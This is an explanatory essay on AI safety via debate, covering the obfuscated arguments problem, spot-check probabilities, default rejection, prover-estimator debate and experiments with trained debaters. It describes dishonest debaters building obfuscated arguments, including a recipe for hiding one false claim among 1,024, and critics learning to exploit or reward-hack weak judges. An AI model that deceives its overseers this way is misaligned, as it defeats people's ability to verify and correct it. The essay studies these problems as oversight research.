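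In the paper's only experiment, a small one, two programs saw a handwritten digit while the judge, also a program, saw just six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge recognised 59.4 percent of the digits. When the two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge picked the right digit 88.9 percent of the time, even though the second program could argue for whichever wrong digit worked best. This is encouraging, but neither program could lie about a pixel, and an error is hard to hide in a game of six moves.

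### Human debaters and physics questions

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how people can get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. Language models were then too weak for a real test, so people played the AI systems. These debaters knew a good deal of physics and argued about problems such as what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. The judges were paid online workers. To find people who could reason but didn't know the physics, the researchers accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

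The researchers found remedies for some of the dishonest debaters' tricks. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice with its air bubble in one place and the ice alone in another. The researchers responded with a form of cross-examination in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater that doesn't know what came later in the debate. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy. Debaters also steered away from their weak points, so the researchers let either side give up a small part of its score to choose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is gets the points back by reaching it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

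The researchers had no remedy for one further problem. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Such an argument has many steps, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Both know that the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Paying to choose the next claim doesn't help, because the honest debater doesn't know which claim to choose.

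Irving and others had seen years earlier that perfect play might require impossible amounts of computation. The new observation was that the problem came up in ordinary-language debates between people. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Barnes told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown it by experiment. They had come up with a number of these arguments and judged, from looking them over, that someone could become good at producing them with practice. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the errors, which would have been a fairly direct test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also calls obfuscation a likely outcome in some settings, but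 it cites the same work, so it isn't independent support.

Other experiments with people went better for debate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one in which competitive debaters, including about half of New York University's debate team, argued about a story that the judge had not seen. Judges did significantly better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But the experiment tested only one kind of question, which was unusually favourable to debate. A debater who knows the story can probably find the passage that contradicts a false claim, whereas neither side knows where to look for the error in an obfuscated argument.

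### Why an honest argument can look the same

The judge's task is hard because honest arguments can also lead to this situation. An honest debater may need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a mistake but say they can't find it. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who says it contains an error. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and any step the judge checks in a dishonest one will almost always be correct too.

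The judge doesn't know how likely the objector would be to find an error if the argument contained one. If the probability were 95 percent, the objector's failure to name an error would be strong evidence that the argument is sound, but at 1 percent it would be almost no evidence. Barnes and Christiano therefore count an argument as a hard case only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent should have been able to find a flaw. That claim about the opponent may be false, the debater may not know whether it's true, or the debater may know it from having seen many similar problems, which is difficult to turn into an argument that a layperson can check.

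A judge might instead look for warning signs, as Aaronson did with manuscripts. Barnes and Christiano considered two, but honest arguments can show either one. The first is that the argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached its belief, which is also true when an honest debater relied on intuition and has to construct a different argument for the judge. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step, as some honest arguments do. Barnes told Filan that she might find a bad argument about mechanics fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge who knows less than the debaters usually won't know either.

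Honest arguments can also require more precision than a judge has. The researchers wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each already contained around 30 claims. When they reached claims simple enough to judge, the gap between the two sides was at most about 100 percent versus 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

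These small differences matter because they accumulate. If 30 independent claims each have a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74 percent. At 96 percent each, it is 29 percent. A judge who can't tell 96 percent from 99 therefore can't tell whether the whole argument is probably right.

### The RSA-2048 illustration

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors apart from itself. Showing that it does is easy, but finding them is extraordinarily hard.

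A calculation can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91, which is 7 × 13, can't be prime. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even for numbers as long as RSA-2048.

The honest debater reports that a test of this kind finds RSA-2048 composite (not prime). It supports the test with a lemma and argues that, if the lemma is true, every number the test finds composite is composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore none at all.

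The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but it doesn't know which. If it could reliably tell, it could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the test on smaller and smaller ranges. Splitting the claims further doesn't expose the error either. For 91, we could divide the numbers from 1 to 90 into nine blocks of ten and claim that each block contains no prime factor. Only the claims about the blocks containing 7 and 13 would be false. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) notes that at most two claims can be false for RSA-2048, however many blocks there are, so with 10,000 blocks at least 9,998 would be true.

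The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that the proof behind the primality test contains a mistake but that it doesn't know whether the mistake is in the lemma or in the conclusion drawn from it. However far the debaters break the two arguments down, they end at some small claim that one side calls true and the other calls very probably true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be almost no evidence that the number is prime. They expect the two kinds of argument to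 be harder to tell apart in realistic cases, and they point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 proof is one example.

### What spot checks yield

If neither debater can point to the bad step, the judge can still check some steps at random. Suppose that an argument has 10,000 steps and that, if it is unsound, exactly one of them is wrong. The judge checks 100 and never misjudges a step. The chance of hitting the bad one is 100/10,000, or 1 percent, so an unsound argument passes the check 99 percent of the time. A sound one always passes, and the likelihood ratio for passing is:

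1 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.01

A judge who began at 50 percent therefore ends at 50.3 percent. Checking more steps helps slowly at first:

| Steps checked out of 10,000 | Chance of finding the one flaw | Chance that the argument is sound if the judge finds no flaw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 90.9% |
| 9,900 | 99% | 99.0% |

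To become 95 percent sure, the judge would have to check about 9,470 of the 10,000 steps, so the debate would save hardly any work. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone who can check that many steps may as well have both debaters write out their arguments in full and run a checker over them, such as a model trained to imitate a human judge.

Real judges also make mistakes, which makes things worse. Suppose the judge wrongly faults one correct step in 1,000 but always recognises the incorrect step in an unsound argument. In 100 checks, a sound argument then has a 9.5 percent chance of drawing an objection, and an unsound argument has a 10.4 percent chance. If the judge reports an error, the chance that the argument is sound falls only from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

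Spot checks work much better if an argument can still hold despite a few errors. Suppose an argument fails only if at least 500 of its 10,000 steps are wrong. If it does fail, the chance that 100 random checks miss every wrong step is at most about 0.6 percent, so a clean result raises the judge's confidence in the argument from 50 percent to more than 99 percent.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example of an argument with this kind of tolerance. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critical flaws in a few of them don't change what the majority found. A mathematical proof usually doesn't have this tolerance.

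### Which arguments the judge can trust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate may be able to establish an argument only if the debaters could find its flaws by searching at random. The argument has to be small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. How small depends on the debaters' computing power, so the argument may still be far too long for an unaided person to check. But they had expected skilled debaters to explore a few branches of an argument too large for anyone to write down, and so show that the whole argument could be trusted.

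They express the new limit with a complexity class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a wizard who can compute anything, writes out a proof. Arthur, who has limited time, reads it and may toss coins to decide what to test. A problem belongs to MA if Merlin can convince Arthur of a correct "yes" with high probability and has only a small chance of convincing him of a false one. MA is close to NP, with some allowance for chance. The proof must be short enough to write out in full, so its length can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

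The prime-counting game can fail when debaters have limited computing power. Debaters with ordinary computers can test every number below a million, so the honest one will always know which half of a false count to challenge. Counting the primes below RSA-2048 this way would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ tests. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, the judge would still need only about 2,000 halvings and one final test. Real debaters can't run 10⁶⁰⁰ tests, and unless they know a much better way to count, the honest one can't tell which half is false.

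A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters first write out their complete arguments in language the judge understands, then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice, but that it only covers questions whose arguments are short enough to write down. Later protocols are meant to relax this limit.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument of the required kind. An expert can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of an answer but be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI system may likewise rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, then on each half of whichever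 half the opponent challenged, and so on. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a reasonably efficient system would have discarded that information.

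## Whether the judge should reject what cannot be checked

A judge who can't tell a sound long argument from an obfuscated one could adopt default rejection, which means accepting no argument too long to check with the effort available. An obfuscated argument would then never persuade the judge. Beth Barnes doesn't dispute this. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she explained that in her original post she had asked how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and had not denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated.

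Paul Christiano described a drawback of such a rule in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. Refusing, he said, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". He also thinks developers can't go slowly while others go fast, so a company that refuses every design it can't check may fall behind one that approves them.

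Rejecting a proof without finding its error works in mathematics largely because a problem can stay open, authors mostly don't adapt to their readers, a later reader can reverse a dismissal, and people often know how hard others have looked for an error. A debate judge may have none of these advantages. I infer this comparison from the mathematical cases, not from experiments on judges.

### Leaving the question open

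Aaronson rejected Deolalikar's proof that P ≠ NP without accepting that P = NP. In the 2018 debate game, however, the judge has to pick a winner, so rejecting one debater's argument means accepting the other's answer. Suppose an honest debater says that a bridge design is safe and needs a long calculation to show it. The opponent says that the design is unsafe and that the calculation contains an error somewhere. If the judge rejects the calculation by default, the opponent wins without proving either claim, and the judge wrongly concludes that the design is unsafe.

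A judge who may answer "undecided" avoids this. In the table below, one debater proposes an answer and the other disputes it. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and an undecided verdict 0, and the proposer's payoff comes first. (The payoffs are an illustration and don't come from a published protocol.)

| The proposer's argument | Judge accepts unless someone finds an error | Judge must pick a winner and rejects what nobody can check | Judge may leave the question undecided |
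|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and the judge can check it | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Honest, but too long to check | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Dishonest, and too long to check | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Dishonest, and the opponent finds the error | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

When the honest and dishonest arguments are both too long to check, the judge can't tell them apart, so any rule must give both the same payoff. But a rule can change which arguments the debaters choose to make.

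If the judge can answer "undecided", the opponent no longer wins merely by alleging an error, but a dishonest proposer has a reason to pad its argument. It gets −1 for a short false argument once the opponent finds the error, and 0 for one that is too long to check. The judge could remove this incentive by giving the proposer −1 and the opponent 0 for an undecided verdict. An honest proposer would then have good reason to look for a shorter argument. The opponent would still prefer an undecided verdict to a defeat, so it would try to make checkable arguments look uncheckable.

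Suppose the proposer may also decline to answer, for a payoff of 0. If it is honest and the judge has a chance c of being able to check its argument, its expected payoff from arguing is c − (1 − c), which is positive only if c is above one half. An honest proposer with only a long argument will therefore decline to answer. The judge then doesn't get the answer, as Christiano feared, but doesn't adopt the opponent's false one either.

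The judge could also score probabilities instead of declaring a winner. Barnes and Christiano did this because picking winners rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. A judge who favours whoever assigned the truth a higher probability will prefer the dishonest debater 98 percent of the time. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, for an average of about 0.09 less. But the judge can't score either debater until someone finds out whether the claim is true, which doesn't happen when the argument can't be checked.

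### Debaters who adapt to the rule

The people on Woeginger's list would mostly have written the same proofs whatever complexity theorists thought of such proofs. But a trained debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so changing the judge's rule changes the arguments the debater learns to make.

Suppose a judge receives 100 long arguments, only 10 of them sound, and so starts rejecting long arguments. In 85 of the 90 unsound cases, the dishonest debater learns to give a short, plausible argument instead. If the honest debaters have no shorter argument and keep using the long ones, 10 of the remaining 15 long arguments are sound. The judge adopted the rule because the base rate was 10 percent, but the rule itself raised it to 67 percent. If training also teaches the honest debaters to give up, the rate could end up almost anywhere. The judge would have to measure it again after every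 change to the rule, using questions with known answers.

Dishonest debaters can also produce obfuscated arguments deliberately, at least in formal logic. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then splits each assertion in a similar way, and after ten rounds of splitting has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. For ordinary language, the recipe includes choosing assertions that sound like those of an honest debater, so a warning sign may soon stop working if debaters know the judge looks for it.

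*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (July 2026) describes debates about competition mathematics in which one AI proposed a solution, another criticised it and a weaker model judged it. The solutions became more accurate over training, but in the longer version of the debate the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. This happened more gradually with a stronger judge. The critic learned to exploit the judge in these experiments and in similar ones that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

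The solutions could keep improving while the judge rejected so many good ones because a judge can be far too dismissive to advise on decisions and still be of some use in training. Suppose the judge accepts 5 percent of correct solutions and 1 percent of wrong ones (invented figures). A correct solution is then rewarded five times as often as a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer toward correct solutions. But someone who used this judge to choose solutions would lose 95 percent of the good ones. The evidence that such a dismissive judge can help in training is thin, since the published curves come from a single random seed and the experimenters had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison method.

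### Decisions that nobody can reverse

The specialists who dismissed Heegner's proof in 1952 wronged him, but Stark and Deuring could still reread the paper in the 1960s. People may have to decide sooner than that on a plan that an AI system proposes, and if they carry out a bad plan they may be unable to undo it.

Suppose that rejecting a plan leaves everything as it was. Accepting it is then worthwhile if:

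p × B > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the chance that the argument for the plan is sound, B is the benefit if it is and H is the harm if it isn't. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, p has to exceed 99 percent. The judge who checked 100 of an argument's 10,000 steps reached only 50.3 percent, so should reject the plan. If people could try the plan and easily undo it, so that the harm was a tenth of the benefit, p would only have to exceed 9 percent, and rejecting the plan by default would be a mistake.

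Rejecting an argument can also do harm, though. Suppose an AI system warns that a dam will fail tonight, and its argument is too long to check. Evacuating the valley unnecessarily would be a nuisance, but ignoring a sound warning could kill thousands of people, so a judge who rejects this argument by default is being reckless. The judge has to consider which mistake people could recover from, and that depends on the decision as much as on the argument.

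Researchers who want to use debate have limited their claims in a similar way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument relies on continued training to correct the system, which the paper claims is good enough only in low-stakes contexts, roughly those where no single mistake is disastrous. Even there, the argument also needs a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem.

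### Whether the opponent would have found the flaw

Several experts had raised much the same objections to Deolalikar's manuscript, so people could roughly estimate the detection probability. A debate judge hears from only one opponent, and according to Barnes and Christiano, the honest side may be unable to convince the judge that this opponent would have found a flaw if one existed.

A commenter on their post proposed that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the dishonest argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. An expert may be able to say only that they have done a lot of physics problems and that one approach feels messier than another. The second debate could also have the same problem as the first, since the argument for suspecting another argument may itself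 be too long to check.

Aaronson had such a feeling about Deolalikar's proof, and his experience made it some evidence. A judge might test a debater's suspicions by counting how often they were right on questions with known answers. The judge could also plant errors in sound arguments and see how many the opponent finds. If it found 180 out of 200, the detection probability would be 0.9, and its failure to find an error in a new argument would multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 10. But a dishonest debater has an incentive to choose an error that is much harder to find than the planted ones. If the probability of detecting that error is 0.01, failing to find one multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

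*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) tries to make the test problems as hard as the real ones. It considers a debater who divides the numbers below RSA-2048 into blocks and claims that no block contains a prime factor. The opponent could multiply two large primes it already knows and ask a fresh copy of that debater which blocks contain the factors. If the copy can't find them, the debater's assurances about RSA-2048 give no reason to believe its claim.

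This works only if the opponent can make up a problem together with its answer, and if the copy can't tell that problem from a real one. For some problems, the first condition can't be met. Producing a Bitcoin mining puzzle together with its answer, for example, is about as hard as solving one. A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". That would count against the debater only if the two problems were known to be similarly hard, and the researchers conceded that they didn't know how to state that similarity precisely.

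The harm done by default rejection depends on how many sound arguments nobody can check, and the physics debates of 2019 may make such arguments seem more common than they are. The problems were meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve such a problem one way often can't assess a different approach, but a few weeks of practice might be enough to learn how to refute the misleading arguments. The debaters also couldn't test predictions, though melting some ice in a glass of water can settle a dispute about icebergs that a hundred pages of argument would not.

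Debate might also be useful even if it doesn't reveal everything an AI system knows. To prevent a catastrophe, people need to learn that a plan would cause one, which may be much easier than settling every subtle question about the plan. These are good reasons to keep working on debate, but they help least with the decisions where default rejection is most attractive, because nobody can safely test whether a plan would cause a catastrophe by carrying it out.

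### Prover-estimator debate

The scoring in prover-estimator debate rejects an argument by default. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced this protocol in 2025 and published a corrected version in July 2026. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability of each subclaim but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, and if neither can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

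The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which in turn makes the original claim true or false. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
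5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a human judge decides the last one, and the score compares the estimator's probability with the judge's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise in every round, so exposing a lie late in the debate outweighs what the liar gained earlier.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In the older game, the opponent had to pick the false one and would be right one time in ten. Here the estimator predicts that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and claims that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and the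 prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gains nothing from the obfuscation.

An honest prover can run into trouble because a dishonest estimator can say the same thing about ten true subclaims. The prover again picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, and this time the prover is right. But the estimator can split that subclaim's 10 percent of doubt among ten smaller ones, giving each a 99 percent chance. After four splits, or 10,000 basic steps, the estimator gives the last claim a 99.99 percent chance of being true. The judge finds that it is true, so the estimator is off by only 0.01 percentage points. The estimator lied about the whole argument, yet each of its answers was nearly consistent with the one before.

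### What stability requires

The protocol therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from those answers has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give ρ = 4 for the argument that a drug works because two thirds of the studies say so. The majority disappears if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If that quarter is picked at random, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, while the conclusion has a 100 percent chance of failing, which is four times as high. If every level of a four-level argument is this stable, an estimator that gives a false estimate for the whole argument and stays consistent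 must be off by at least 1/256, or about 0.4 percentage points, at the end. That is about 39 times the error in the example with ten subclaims that all had to be true.

They prove that if the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, where d is the number of levels, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that if the prover answers some share of the questions wrongly, some estimator can reduce its average payoff by about the same share without using much more computing power than the prover. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The second result doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't reliably gain a reward by using an unstable argument, though an honest prover may lose with one. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it has no way to distinguish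 the true ones from the false.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error. It defined stability in terms of each subclaim's probability given the answers to the others, whereas the corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and became coauthors.

### What the theorem leaves open

Barnes admired the technical work but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, where an honest debater had a sound argument and couldn't get the judge to trust it. She thought the problem could be resolved in two ways. Obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for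 what they know. Or someone may devise a protocol that detects when the debaters would easily have spotted the flawed part. Geoffrey Irving agreed with her and hoped for more experiments with people and more sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

Jacob Pfau suggested one such set, in which only the debaters would see a proof from a textbook and the question would be whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's proof is the natural one. Barnes expected this kind of judgement to be hard to defend step by step.

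Mathematical proofs are about the worst case for stability. Barnes said in 2025 that a proof which needs every step to be correct fails the stability condition. The corrected definition allows such proofs, because ρ can be as large as the number of subclaims, but the protocol then has no advantage over checking steps at random. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With four levels, that is about 256 debates if ρ is 4 and 10,000 if the argument needs all ten subclaims at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave only the less precise ones to prover-estimator debate.

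For other subjects, a prover can make an argument stable by finding many independent pieces of evidence, but people may be poor judges of independence. Three newspaper reports based on one press release are a single piece of evidence. Presenting many pieces at once also raises the proof's upper limit on the estimator's computation, which includes the factor q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about 800 billion for twelve. An estimator trained in practice may need far less computation, but the guarantee is practical only if the prover presents its evidence a few pieces at a time.

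The guarantee also assumes that the two AIs know roughly the same things. A reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. Another reader pointed out that people might be consistently biased, for instance by finding cheerful claims more probable. Irving called this a big issue. As an example, he said that organisations plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

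Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that training rewards a prover for being right more often, not that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. A judge deciding on a single plan that can't be checked would still have to weigh the chance that the plan is sound against the harm if it isn't.

### Experiments with trained debaters

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first experiment in which training models to debate made the judge more accurate. Later experiments tested when debate helps and how much of the benefit comes from training both sides.

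The judge's ability seems to matter a good deal. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI, on questions about code, logic and mathematics. They found that debate was better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. This is a worry for default rejection too, because a judge below that level may be unable to tell which arguments can be checked.

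More rounds of debate can also help. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* generated several outputs from a model and kept the one that scored best, which imitates some of the effects of training with less compute. This selection sometimes produced arguments that suited the judge without being better, and adding rounds reduced the problem. Improving both debaters did no better, within the margin of error, than improving only the proposer against a fixed critic. If that holds more widely, much of the benefit comes from having a critic at all. A fixed critic would also give the judge a steadier detection probability, at least until the proposer learned what the critic misses.

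Brown-Cohen and Kenton, at Google DeepMind, trained models on mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers rose to a peak and then fell. With a critic, a setup called debate, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the peak without a critic and the peak of a model trained on the true answers. If those two peaks were 60 and 80 percent (invented figures), debate would reach 69 percent.

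They call their protocol conservative because the proposer has to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution. They accept this because they discard the debate after training and keep only the model's first answer, so wrongly rejecting a solution loses only some training signal. The result is encouraging about ordinary errors. But solutions to competition problems are short enough for a capable reader to check from beginning to end, so the result provides little evidence about arguments in which neither side can find the flaw.

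In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages, in what they describe as the first complete trial with trained language models. A larger model stood in for the human judge, and the estimator learned to match its verdicts. The models settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and the debates did not lead to truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale, and that training may not produce honest behaviour even when the rewards favour honesty in theory.

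Their experiment can't settle that. Both debaters started from a model with only a billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and trained for at most 100 rounds. In the comparison runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Results from a model this weak can't show whether a capable estimator would defeat an obfuscated argument. A better test would use strong models on questions for which experimenters had built obfuscated arguments in advance, and would count how many sound arguments the protocol rejected as well as how many false ones.
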